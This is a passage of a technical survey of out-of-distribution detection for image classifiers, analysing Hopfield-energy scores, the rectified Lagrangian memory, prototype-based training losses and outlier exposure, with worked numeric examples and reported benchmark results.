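The detector now needs only one mean per class and has no inverse temperature to choose. This saves memory and some computing time, although comparing an input with many stored vectors does not take very long. Hofmann and colleagues found that comparing each image with 100,000 vectors added 7.5% to the running time of a ResNet-18 and 2% to that of a ResNet-50.

Subtracting (1/β) log N does not change the ranking when all classes have the same number of stored patterns, as is nearly the case for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 if the detector keeps only correctly classified images. When the numbers differ, omitting this correction favors classes with more patterns. At β = 0.01, a class with ten times as many stored patterns as another would gain an advantage of log(10)/0.01 ≈ 230, far more than the inner product of 16 that is typical for the running example.

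SHE leaves out the variance term, which matters in the earlier example of a class with half its members at (4, 2) and half at (4, −2). For the query (4, 2), the inner products with the two groups are 20 and 12. Their mean and variance are both 16, so at β = 0.1 the expansion gives 16 + 0.05 × 16 = 16.80. The exact value is 16.78. For the query (4, 0), both inner products are 16, so the HE score is 16 at any β. HE therefore scores the real member of the class higher than the empty spot between the groups, whereas SHE gives both a score of 16.

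HE gives an even higher score to (4, 4), however, where no members lie. At β = 1, after subtracting log 2, the scores are:

| Query | SHE | HE | HE minus half the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), between the groups | 16 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| (4, 2), in one group | 16 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| (4, 4), beyond the groups | 16 | 23.3 | 7.3 |

Only the last column, which restores the quadratic term, ranks the real member first.

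This is a general property of the variance term. If C_c is the covariance matrix of the predicted class, the variance of the inner products is hᵀC_c h, so

S_HE ≈ μ_c·h + (β/2) hᵀC_c h

after the correction for the number of patterns. For a large sample from a Gaussian class, the expansion has no further terms. The second term is largest for feature vectors that extend far along the directions in which the class varies most, and it rises with the square of their length. With variances of 4 and 0.25 for class A and β = 0.01, it adds 0.3 to the score of P and 1.6 to that of R. Keeping more of the memory's detail thus widens R's lead over P.

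Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, state that SHE detects OOD inputs better than HE, even though SHE only approximates HE. The variance term may be one reason, since it can amplify differences in length that have little to do with familiarity. In two extensions of HE that use outlier images, Hofmann and colleagues obtained the best results on their OOD test sets with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. Such small values suggest that averaging over many patterns was more useful than finding the closest one, though the effect of β also depends on the scale of the features.

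SHE retains little of the associative memory it comes from. Dense memories get their capacity from a steep function that lets the best match dominate, and the limit of small β removes that steepness. The resulting score is an inner product with a class mean, which could have been proposed without reference to energy or recall.

### What dropping the quadratic term does

For the running example, with the two class means stored and β = 1, the scores and the full energy are:

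| Query | Inner product with A | Log-sum-exp over both means | Half the squared length | Energy without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical of A) | 16 | 16.0 | 8.1 | −7.9 |
| Q (weak, ambiguous) | 4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | −3.7 |
| R (far beyond A) | 36 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 5.0 |

Low energy means familiar, so the full energy correctly ranks P as the most familiar and R as the least. Adding C (8.7 here) to the energies gives 0.8, 5.0 and 13.7, which are close to half the squared distances to the nearest mean (0.1, 5 and 13). Without the quadratic term, R gets the highest score by a wide margin.

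The reason becomes clear when a query moves away from the origin in the direction of class A. At the point (t, 0), the inner product with the mean of A is 4t, and the energy from this pattern alone is

−4t + ½t²

The energy falls until t = 4, where the query reaches the mean, then rises, returning to its value at the origin when t = 8. Without the quadratic term, only −4t remains, and the energy falls without limit. This is because the inner product keeps increasing with evidence for class A, even after the query has passed the mean.

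In general, the SHE score is a product of three quantities:

μ_c·h = ‖μ_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the feature vector and the class mean. At a given angle, doubling the length of h doubles the score. R and P differ by less than a degree in their angle to the mean of A, so their scores differ almost entirely because R is more than twice as long.

Ramsauer and colleagues added the quadratic term to stop the state from growing during recall. HE evaluates the energy once and never updates the query, so it does not need the term for that purpose, but this does not show that dropping the term improves the score. A stronger argument for dropping it is that feature length can be informative. On a network like the one Sun and colleagues tested, where ID images have longer feature vectors, a score that rises with length uses this difference, while the quadratic term counteracts it.

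Suppose a class mean has length 9. A typical member has length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 with the mean, an unusually long member has length 14 and the same cosine, and an OOD input has length 6 and a cosine of 0.7. The two scores are then:

| Input | Inner product | Inner product minus half the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member | 81.0 | 31.0 |
| Long member | 113.4 | 15.4 |
| OOD input | 37.8 | 19.8 |

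The inner product separates both members from the OOD input. Restoring the quadratic term places the OOD input above the long member, because the term penalizes unusual length even when the direction is right. Classes whose feature lengths vary widely, such as those Müller and Hein found in SwinV2-B, would produce many such cases.

The argument fails when OOD inputs have longer vectors than in-distribution inputs, as NINCO images often did in Müller and Hein's tests. Whether dropping the quadratic term is justified therefore depends on how the particular network responds to unfamiliar images.

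The choice also affects whether the score has a probabilistic meaning. An energy function E can define a probability density proportional to exp(−βE) if this expression has a finite integral. The quadratic term ensures that it does, and the density is a mixture of Gaussians when the patterns have equal length. Without the term, the expression grows without limit in some directions, so it cannot be a density over the whole feature space. Moriai and colleagues criticize the HE detector for lacking a theory of how its energy relates to probability.

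### Differences in length between classes

The lengths of the class means also matter, because one threshold applies to all classes. Suppose class A keeps its mean at (4, 0) but the mean of class B moves to (0, 8). An input at its class mean then has a SHE score of 16 in class A and 64 in class B. A threshold low enough to accept the input at the mean of A also accepts the point (0, 2), which is a quarter of the way from the origin to the mean of B.

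Restoring the quadratic term of the continuous energy does not fully solve this problem. Without C, the energy is −8 at the mean of A and −32 at the mean of B, so typical members of B still score as more familiar. A squared distance would subtract ½‖μₖ‖² for each class separately, whereas C contains only the length of the longest pattern and is the same for every class. The energy is comparable across classes only if their patterns have similar lengths.

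Scaling all the vectors to length 1 avoids both problems. The quadratic term is then ½ for every input, so leaving it out changes nothing. Hofmann and colleagues scale their vectors this way in Hopfield Boosting, which trains the network with outlier images, and note that HE and SHE use unscaled features. But scaling, like the cosine score, discards the excess length that distinguishes R from P. The full energy on unscaled vectors is the only version that can reject R for being too long.

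### Predicted class or best-matching class

Software packages differ in which class mean they use for SHE. Following the original definition, pytorch-ood takes the inner product with the mean of the predicted class. It then reverses the sign because the library gives higher scores to unfamiliar inputs. Another library, oodeel, takes the largest inner product over all the classes, according to its tutorial *SHE (Simplified Hopfield Energy) method*.

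In the running example, the two versions agree because the class means are proportional to the classifier's weights and the biases are zero. They can disagree when the means and weights are not proportional. With means at (4, 0) and (0, 8) and the usual weights, a query at (3, 2) has logits of 3 and 2, so the classifier predicts A. The query's inner product is 12 with the mean of A and 16 with the mean of B, so the first version returns 12 and the second returns 16.

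The second version never gives a lower score than the first. This may help a known image that the classifier has assigned to the wrong class, but it also gives an OOD image more chances to match. Results for "SHE" from different libraries are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Results for HE and SHE

Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested their detectors on nine OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data, and report that SHE outperformed the best earlier methods. These experiments used small images and at most 100 known classes, so they do not show how the score behaves with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

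Hofmann and colleagues later compared HE and SHE using a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10. The LSUN and iSUN datasets in their comparison consist of scenes:

| OOD data | HE FPR95 | SHE FPR95 | HE AUROC | SHE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.8% | 35.1% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 17.7% | 18.2% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 20.7% | 21.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Textures | 46.3% | 46.2% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
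| iSUN | 22.5% | 23.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Places365 | 41.6% | 42.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Average | 30.8% | 31.2% | 92.4% | 92.6% |

HE has a slightly lower average FPR95, but SHE has a slightly higher average AUROC, so the simplified score has no clear advantage in this comparison. Replacing thousands of stored patterns per class with their mean loses almost no detection performance on this network.

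Hofmann and colleagues also tried a version that ignores the predicted class and uses the joined features of two layers. It reached an average FPR95 of 28.2% and an AUROC of 93.9%. They chose the two layers by searching all combinations for the best performance, which favours this version. They describe a noticeable drop from the results that Zhang, Fu and colleagues published, and suspect that the earlier network benefited from strong image augmentation during training. If they are right, much of SHE's original performance came from the features rather than the score.

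The two demonstrations in the oodeel tutorial also gave very different results. With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and features from three inner layers, SHE reached an AUROC of 99.1% on SVHN, well above the 92.8% measured by Hofmann and colleagues. They used a different network, different layers and a different choice of class mean, so the gap has no single obvious cause. In the other demonstration, a small network learned the digits 0 to 4 and the detector had to recognize the digits 5 to 9 as unfamiliar. The tutorial reports an AUROC of 54.4%, barely better than chance, although the code draws the known digits for this test from the same training images used to compute the class means, which should have made the task easier.

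## An associative memory that can report no match

HE and SHE evaluate a feature vector once and never run the memory's recall. Moriai and colleagues object that this is theoretically inconsistent. Running recall would take every query, familiar or not, to a pattern tied to known data. They therefore redesign the memory so that recall can take unmatched queries to a pattern that isn't tied to known data.

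### Where recall takes an unfamiliar query

The Hopfield update averages the stored patterns, so after one step the state is a mixture of them, however little the query resembled any of them. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the state may then settle near one pattern or near an average of several. Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026), in *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, explain that the exponential function never reaches zero, so every pattern has some influence at any distance. Recall therefore reaches an energy minimum from any starting point.

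This erases the differences that a detector uses. In the running example, with the two class means stored and β = 1, P and R start with energies of −7.9 and 5.0. One update moves both to the mean of class A, where the energy is −8.0. Moriai and colleagues observed the same effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with LSUN scenes as the OOD images. The OOD images started with higher energies than the ID images, but by the fourth update the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart.

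HE can still work as a detector because it uses the energy before the first update, when the gap is still there. The objection matters more for a system that uses the recalled pattern, since that pattern gives no sign that the query was unfamiliar.

### Lagrangians for two groups of neurons

The redesign changes a function called a Lagrangian, which comes from Krotov and Hopfield's *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020). Their network has two groups of neurons. Feature neurons hold the state q, with one number per feature, and memory neurons hold a vector s, with one number per stored pattern. Connections run only between the groups, and their strengths are the entries of the pattern matrix X.

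Each group has a Lagrangian, a function of the group's state whose derivatives are the neurons' outputs. The modern Hopfield network uses these two:

feature neurons: ½‖q‖², with outputs q

memory neurons: L(s) = lse(β, s), with outputs softmax(βs)

If the memory neurons react much faster than the feature neurons, s always equals Xᵀq, the list of inner products between the state and the patterns. The feature neurons then move towards X softmax(βXᵀq), and a full step in that direction is the usual Hopfield update. The energy of the whole network reduces to

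E(q) = ½‖q‖² − L(Xᵀq)

which is the modern Hopfield energy without its constant. Replacing L therefore changes both the energy and the update. Krotov and Hopfield proved that the energy cannot rise during recall if both Lagrangians are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards.

### The rectified Lagrangian

Moriai and colleagues replace the memory neurons' Lagrangian with a rectified version, RecLag:

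L(s) = max( (1/β) log [ (1/γ) Σᵢ exp(βsᵢ) ], 0 )

Dividing the sum by the positive constant γ lowers the log-sum-exp by log(γ)/β but leaves its derivatives unchanged. The maximum then replaces negative values with zero, as a ReLU unit does. Where L is constantly zero, its derivatives are also zero, so the memory neurons have no output. The update becomes

q_new = X softmax(βXᵀq) if Σᵢ exp(βsᵢ) ≥ γ

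q_new = 0 otherwise

A query that matches the patterns strongly enough goes through ordinary recall, and any other query goes to the origin. The new L is still convex because it is the maximum of two convex functions.

Suppose γ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in the running example. The log-sum-exp must then reach 10 for ordinary recall. It is 16.0 for P, 4.7 for Q and 36.0 for R. P therefore correctly goes to the mean of class A and Q correctly goes to the origin, but R wrongly goes to the mean of A.

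Along the axis of class A, the energy at the point (t, 0) is ½t² until t = 2.5 and about ½t² − 4t + 10 after that. It rises from 0 at the origin to 3.1 at t = 2.5, then falls to 2 at the class mean. The ridge at 2.5 separates the queries that go to the origin from those that reach the mean. Since the origin has less energy than the mean, low energy after recall no longer indicates familiarity. If γ were above about e¹⁶, the memory could recall nothing, because even queries at the class means would go to the origin.

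### What the theorems guarantee

Moriai and colleagues prove that the origin attracts all sufficiently close states, whatever the stored patterns, when γ is larger than the number of memory neurons N. At the origin every inner product is zero, so the sum of exponentials is exactly N. This is below γ, so the state stays at the origin. The sum changes continuously, so it also remains below γ in a small ball around the origin. With m features and Ξ for the largest absolute entry of X, the proof gives this ball a radius of

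log(γ/N) / (mβΞ)

The radius in the example is 1.2, which is conservative because the memory rejects points on the axis of class A up to 2.5. If γ were smaller than N, the origin would generally not be a fixed point, and a query sent there would move to the average of the stored patterns at the next update. Another theorem shows that RecLag includes the ordinary memory as a limit, because for any given query, a small enough γ makes every update the same as in the ordinary memory.

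The theorem about probability uses a density that Moriai and colleagues define from the same sum:

p(q) = (1/Z) Σᵢ exp(βxᵢ·q)

The constant Z makes the density p integrate to one over a ball large enough to contain all the data. The update sends q to the origin when the sum is below γ, or equivalently when p(q) < γ/Z, so the rejected region is the region of low density. This follows from the definition of p and is not evidence that real ID features have this density.

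The density is also an odd description of a class. Like the HE score, it has no quadratic term, so R's density is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times P's. RecLag can therefore report that a query has no match when it is too weak, like Q, but not when it is too far out, like R.

Some queries outside the low-density region also end at the origin. The query (5, 5) has a log-sum-exp of 20.7, above 10. Its inner products with the two class means are equal, so the first update moves it to (2, 2). The log-sum-exp there is 8.7, below 10, so the second update moves it to the origin. In this example, only queries almost exactly between the classes behave this way, but for them, checking the density once gives a different answer from running recall to completion.

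### Other energies with room for no match

An energy based on distance can reject R as well. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, replace the exponential with a function that falls to zero:

E(q) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖q − xᵢ‖²)

Each pattern contributes only within a distance of √(2/β). At a point farther than this from every pattern, the energy is infinite and the corresponding density is zero. With β = 0.5, this distance is 2. P is 0.5 from the mean of class A, whereas Q and R are 3.2 and 5.1 from their nearest means, so only P has a match.

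*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) lists eight functions from density estimation that could define such an energy, and all but the Gaussian have a limited reach. Used as a detection score, an energy with limited reach cannot rank queries beyond the reach of every pattern, because it gives them all the same value. Hoover and colleagues designed their energy to store patterns exactly while also creating new ones, not to detect unfamiliar inputs.

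*Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses a smooth method related to RecLag. It adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, as if the memory held one more pattern whose inner product with every query is zero. The weights on the real patterns then add up to less than one, and a weakly matched query shrinks towards the origin. The aim was to let transformer attention ignore irrelevant items, which an ordinary softmax cannot do completely. In the running example, adding 1 hardly affects Q, whose weights still add up to 0.99. Adding e¹⁰ instead would reduce the total to 0.005 and move Q almost to the origin.

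### Learning the stored patterns

HE stores the features of training images. Moriai and colleagues instead learn 250 patterns, each with 512 features, while the classifier stays fixed. For each training feature vector x, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a pattern at random, with probabilities softmax(βXᵀx).
2. Compute the density of x under a Gaussian centred on that pattern, with a covariance matrix that is also learned.
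3. Adjust the patterns and the covariance to make the training vectors more probable.

*分布外データの棄却機能を持つモダンホップフィールドネットワーク* (森合, 井上 and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Japanese poster from the same group, compares this procedure to an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form is only the choice of one pattern. The procedure uses no class labels, and its score does not depend on the classifier's prediction.

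Training uses the density p only to compute the probabilities in the first step, which depend on how the patterns compare with one another, not on the overall level of p. The Gaussian in the second step pulls patterns towards the training features, which should give familiar inputs large inner products. But the objective does not explicitly lower p elsewhere.

During training, Moriai and colleagues scale the features to length 10 and set β to 5. The log-sum-exp then exceeds the largest inner product by at most log(250)/5, or about 1.1, while the inner product of two vectors of length 10 can be as large as 100. The score is therefore close to the inner product with the closest match among 250 learned prototypes, whereas SHE uses the average over a class. The condition γ > 250 is easy to satisfy at this scale, since a threshold of 80 on the log-sum-exp corresponds to γ = e⁴⁰⁰.

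### Results on nine OOD datasets

Moriai and colleagues compared RecLag with output-based scores, HE and SHE, using the same trained network for all detectors in each experiment. The table gives the average FPR95 over nine OOD datasets. WRN-40-2 is a wide residual network. The RecLag figures are means and standard deviations over eleven trials, without the best and the worst:

| Known data | Network | Logit energy | HE | SHE | RecLag |
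|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 15.25% | 7.41% | 7.41% | 5.85 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 14.81% | 6.41% | 6.43% | 5.14 ± 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-2 | 16.79% | 9.70% | 10.00% | 7.47 ± 0.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 | 70.67% | 35.70% | 35.61% | 35.29 ± 1.93% |

With CIFAR-10, RecLag had the lowest average FPR95 on all three networks and the best AUROC in 23 of 27 comparisons. With ResNet-18, its FPR95 was lower than SHE's on Tiny ImageNet (12.1% against 15.8%) but slightly higher on SVHN (18.1% against 17.5%). HE and SHE performed almost equally, although the paper describes SHE as more effective.

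With CIFAR-100, RecLag's results show no clear gain over SHE. Moriai and colleagues conclude that RecLag still outperformed the other methods, but its lead over SHE is 0.32 percentage points, far less than the standard deviation of 1.93. RecLag had a lower FPR95 than SHE on six datasets, in each case by less than one and a half standard deviations. Its FPR95 was higher on Places365, SUN and iNaturalist by 1.7 to 2.4 points, or roughly two to three standard deviations.

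FPR95 varies considerably between experiments. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 森合 and colleagues report averages of 31.5% for logit energy, 5.0% for SHE and 3.6% for RecLag. Logit energy's FPR95 was about half as high in the later paper, while RecLag's lead over SHE hardly changed, from 1.4 to 1.6 points. The differences between these detectors are therefore more informative than their absolute FPR95 values.

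### Whether the attractor causes the improvement

Moriai and colleagues attribute the better results to the new attractor, but they ran no recall dynamics in their benchmark. They scored each image by its initial feature vector, before any update could move that vector to the origin. Here, γ is only the detection threshold. Accepting an image when Σᵢ exp(βsᵢ) ≥ γ, and varying γ to trace the ROC curve, is the same as using the log-sum-exp as an ordinary score.

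An ordinary Hopfield memory with the same 250 patterns and the same β would therefore rank the images in the same order and have the same FPR95 and AUROC. Training the patterns doesn't involve γ or the maximum with zero either, so the attractor cannot have caused the improvement in the table.

The cause must lie in the other differences from HE and SHE. RecLag learns its patterns, compares an input with all of them instead of only those of the predicted class, uses a high β, and scales the features during training. Moriai and colleagues did not test these differences separately. For example, applying the plain log-sum-exp to 250 k-means centres would show whether RecLag's training procedure matters. They also did not compare RecLag with KNN or the Mahalanobis score, which also measure how close an input is to stored features.

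The experiment that tracked scores during recall does test the attractor. On the LSUN scenes, RecLag still separated ID from OOD images after its scores converged, whereas HE no longer did. For detection alone, checking the score before recall would avoid this problem without a new Lagrangian.

An attractor for unmatched queries is more useful when a system needs the recalled pattern itself. 森合 and colleagues have in mind self-driving cars in which the memory would identify the stored data behind a decision, and the car would hand control to a person if nothing matched. RecLag can recall a pattern or report no match through the same process. However, its learned patterns are not training examples, so the system would still need to find the training images closest to the recalled pattern.

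## Training the feature space for detection

The detectors in the earlier sections mostly work with whatever feature vectors an ordinary classifier computes, so any overlap between ID and OOD vectors limits how well they can perform. Let t be the total variation distance between the ID and OOD feature vectors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one region. A detector accepts the vectors in some region, so its acceptance rates for ID and OOD inputs differ by at most t, and

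FPR95 ≥ 95% − t

With t = 60%, every score computed from h has an FPR95 of at least 35%. Only a different encoder can lower this bound.

The effect of training becomes visible when the score stays fixed and only the loss function changes. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, made this comparison with a ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100 as the known data. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets:

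| Training loss | Mahalanobis score | KNN score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (standard softmax training) | 80.2% | not reported |
| Supervised contrastive | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

Sun and colleagues combined the supervised contrastive loss with KNN, and CIDER is the paper's own loss. The cross-entropy network in the first row is not fully comparable with the others because it was trained for 200 passes through the data rather than 500. Replacing the supervised contrastive loss with CIDER lowered FPR95 by 23 points with one score and 13 with the other, whereas changing the score made a difference of at most 7 points. KNN did better on features trained with the supervised contrastive loss, and Mahalanobis did better on those trained with CIDER.

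### CIDER: compact classes, far apart

CIDER uses a projection head, as contrastive training does, and scales the head's output to length 1. Call the result z. Each class has a prototype μₖ, also of length 1, and the model assumes that the vectors of class k follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere:

p(z | k) ∝ exp(μₖ·z / τ)

With the paper's temperature, τ = 0.1, the density at the prototype is about 22,000 times the density at a right angle to it.

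By Bayes' rule, the class probabilities are a softmax over the values μₖ·z/τ. The compactness loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct class, where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the prototype of example i's class:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·μ₍ᵢ₎/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·μₖ/τ) ]

The dispersion loss pushes the K prototypes away from one another:

L_disp = (1/K) Σₖ log [ (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ exp(μₖ·μⱼ/τ) ], with j ≠ k

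CIDER minimizes L_disp + 2 L_comp.

The dispersion loss is needed because the compactness loss can be close to zero while classes are still close together. Suppose two prototypes are 60° apart and an example lies exactly at its own prototype. Its cosines with the two prototypes are 1 and 0.5, so its compactness loss is only 0.007, and moving the prototypes further apart can barely reduce it. The dispersion loss is 5 at this angle, 0 at 90° and −10 at 180°, so minimizing it keeps pushing the classes apart. This helps detection if unfamiliar inputs fall between known classes, as a fox might fall between cats and dogs. An input halfway between two prototypes has a cosine of 0.87 with each if they are 60° apart, but only 0.5 if they are 120° apart.

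The prototypes themselves do not follow the gradient. After each example of class k, CIDER updates a moving average and scales it back to length 1:

μₖ ← normalize(α μₖ + (1 − α) z)

The dispersion loss affects the encoder through the new vectors that enter the prototypes' moving average. In three training runs on CIFAR-10, updating the prototypes with a moving average gave an FPR95 about 5 points lower than learning them by gradient descent, and the results varied less.

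Removing either loss shows what each contributes. With CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Loss | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 75.2% | 85.7% |
| Dispersion only | 2.0% | 54.1% |
| Both | 75.4% | 87.7% |

Dispersion raised AUROC by 2 points on average, but the effect varied by dataset. AUROC rose from 85.8% to 96.3% on the LSUN scenes and fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on Places365. The loss controls only where known classes go, so it cannot ensure that unfamiliar images land in the gaps between them.

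A wider angular gap between ID and OOD images also does not guarantee much better detection. On CIFAR-10, CIDER increased the typical angle between prototypes from 75.5° with the contrastive loss to 87.5°, which is close to the limit of 96.4°, where the average cosine between ten unit vectors reaches its minimum of −1/9. The gap between ID and OOD images, as Ming and colleagues measure it, grew from 29.9° to 42.5°. With the Mahalanobis score, however, FPR95 fell only from 14.6% to 13.0%, and AUROC was almost unchanged (97.4% and 97.3%). The gap is measured between averages, whereas FPR95 depends on the least typical ID images and the OOD images that resemble them.

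### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype forces a varied class into one direction. In the earlier example of a class with half its members at (4, 2) and half at (4, −2), CIDER would try to merge the two groups. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, let each group keep its own prototype. Their method, PALM, gives every class six prototypes μₖⱼ and replaces exp(μₖ·z/τ) in the compactness loss with a weighted sum:

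Σⱼ wⱼ exp(μₖⱼ·z/τ)

The weight wⱼ measures how strongly an example belongs to prototype j. In each batch, PALM computes the weights with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which balances them so that all six prototypes receive examples. It then keeps the five largest weights for each example. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The detector applies an ordinary distance score to the penultimate features, so the prototypes are used only to train the encoder.

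With CIFAR-100 as the known data, PALM's average FPR95 was 28.0% with the Mahalanobis score and 30.2% with KNN. Lu and colleagues report 40.9% for CIDER with KNN, so the gap is 10.7 points when both use the same score. Its size is uncertain, since CIDER's own paper gives a different figure, 46.9%. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings* offers a check by outsiders:

*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) applied the same KNN score to the released models and found an FPR95 of 43.2% for CIDER and 38.3% for PALM. The paper's own method, which places the classes in a curved space suited to hierarchies, reached 35.8%.

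PALM can also learn its prototypes without class labels. In that setting its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.4%, not far above the 40.9% that Lu and colleagues measured for CIDER with labels.

Giving every class the same number of prototypes can make prototypes from different classes nearly identical. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes with a cosine similarity above 0.99, including some between leopards and tigers. Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It fits Gaussian mixtures to features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and selects the mixture size with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The choice therefore uses information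 from outside the known data.

APEX also changes the score by dividing the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class by a factor that grows with the class's "confidence", a log-sum-exp of quality ratings for its prototypes. A log-sum-exp increases with the number of terms, so a class with more prototypes accepts inputs from farther away even if its prototypes are rated no higher than those of other classes.

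Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, adjust the number during training instead. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when its examples are much more spread out than is usual for the class. It removes a prototype when this ratio is low:

distance to the nearest prototype of another class / distance to the nearest prototype of its own class

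The rule removes prototypes on the border between classes, but it may also remove one that represents a rare, distinctive kind of member. Suppose a prototype is at a distance of 0.4 from the nearest prototype of another class. The ratio is 4 if the nearest prototype of its own class is at 0.1, but only 1 if that prototype is also at 0.4 because this kind of member looks unlike the rest. The papers on both adaptive methods report better detection on CIFAR-100 than earlier prototype methods. Researchers have also applied the same spherical model beyond images, for instance to sensor-like sequences in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

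### Synthetic outliers from known features

Prototype losses leave the region between classes empty but never train the network on anything that lies there. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, fill it with artificial examples. Their method first trains a classifier until neural collapse sets in, when each class gathers tightly around its mean and the means are evenly spaced. It then mixes the feature vectors of two images from different classes:

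h_mix = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. No outside images are needed.

Such mixtures lie closer to the global mean than the classes do. If all class means are at distance r from the global mean and θ is the angle between any two of them as seen from there, a mixture of two class means is at distance

r √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − cos θ))

For ten evenly spaced classes, cos θ = −1/9, so an equal mixture of two classes lies at a distance of 0.67r. BootOOD trains the network to place each mixture at one of several target distances, all smaller than the typical in-distribution distance. An extra output layer predicts which target applies, and another loss turns the mixtures away from the classifier's weight vectors. BootOOD removes the extra layer after training.

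The published algorithm differs slightly from this description. It scales each mixture to length 1 before measuring its distance from the global mean, so training can change the distance only by changing the mixture's direction. It also draws a random target distance for every mixture, so the squared-error loss pulls all mixtures towards the average target instead of arranging them at separate distances. Removing the distance training lowered AUROC by 4.2% on CIFAR-100, so the losses do help, but the reason may differ from the one the paper gives.

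BootOOD does not have a score of its own. Wang and colleagues tried five existing scores and used a different one for each dataset. These are their near-OOD results under the OpenOOD protocol, where ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet:

| Known data | Chosen score | AUROC | AUROC of feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Feature length | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Entropy of the softmax | 83.1% | 43.1% |
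| ImageNet-200 | Largest softmax probability | 84.2% | 74.8% |

The training is supposed to give unfamiliar inputs shorter feature vectors, but on CIFAR-100, using vector length to detect OOD images did worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot for the same dataset, which shows longer vectors for ID images and only a narrow overlap. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores on validation data containing only ID images, but ID images alone are not enough to determine which score detects OOD images best.

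The gains over simpler detectors are modest. On CIFAR-10, KNN on an ordinary network reached 90.7%, and on CIFAR-100 the maximum logit reached 81.6%. BootOOD also classified CIFAR-100 images more accurately than the ordinary network, at 78.9% compared with 77.2%. In the running example, feature length would correctly rank Q below P but would rank R, the longest vector, as the most familiar. Mixtures of known features never lie beyond the known classes, so they don't train the network to handle inputs like R.

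### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains on real images from outside the known classes. The network minimizes

L = L_CE + λ L_OOD

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on known images, L_OOD is a loss that involves the outliers, and λ sets its weight. In the original version, L_OOD pushes the softmax probabilities of every outlier towards 1/K for each of the K classes.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to the logit energy E. Their loss penalizes known images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another:

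L_OOD = average of max(0, E(x) − m_ID)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(o))²

Here x is a known image, o is an outlier, and m_ID and m_out are the two limits. This loss sets the absolute level of the energy, which ordinary training leaves undetermined.

Most images in a large outlier collection are easy to distinguish from the known classes, so training on them helps the network little. Later methods therefore use harder outliers. POEM repeatedly draws a plausible linear boundary between known images and outliers, then trains on the outliers closest to it. DOS groups the outliers into clusters and selects those near the boundary from every cluster, which keeps the selection varied. MixOE blends outliers with known images, and DivOE alters outliers to make them harder to recognize as outliers.

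### Hopfield Boosting: two memories and a boundary

Hopfield Boosting, which Hofmann and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the modern Hopfield energy to find the hard outliers, to train on them and to compute the final score. It keeps two memories, a matrix X of known patterns and a matrix O of outlier patterns. All vectors have length 1. For a query z, let

a = lse(β, Xᵀz) and b = lse(β, Oᵀz)

These log-sum-exp values measure how well z matches each memory. The boundary energy is

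E_b(z) = a + b − (2/β) log( exp(βa) + exp(βb) )

The logarithm in the last term, divided by β, is the log-sum-exp over both memories combined.

The formula has a simple probabilistic meaning. Suppose each stored pattern is the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1/β in every direction, the memories are of equal size, and a query is equally likely to come from either. For vectors of length 1, the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(βx·z), so Bayes' rule gives

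p(ID | z) = exp(βa) / (exp(βa) + exp(βb))

and p(outlier | z) is the remainder. Multiplying E_b by β and taking the exponential gives exp(βa) exp(βb) / (exp(βa) + exp(βb))², which is the product of the two probabilities. Therefore

E_b(z) = (1/β) log [ p(ID | z) · p(outlier | z) ]

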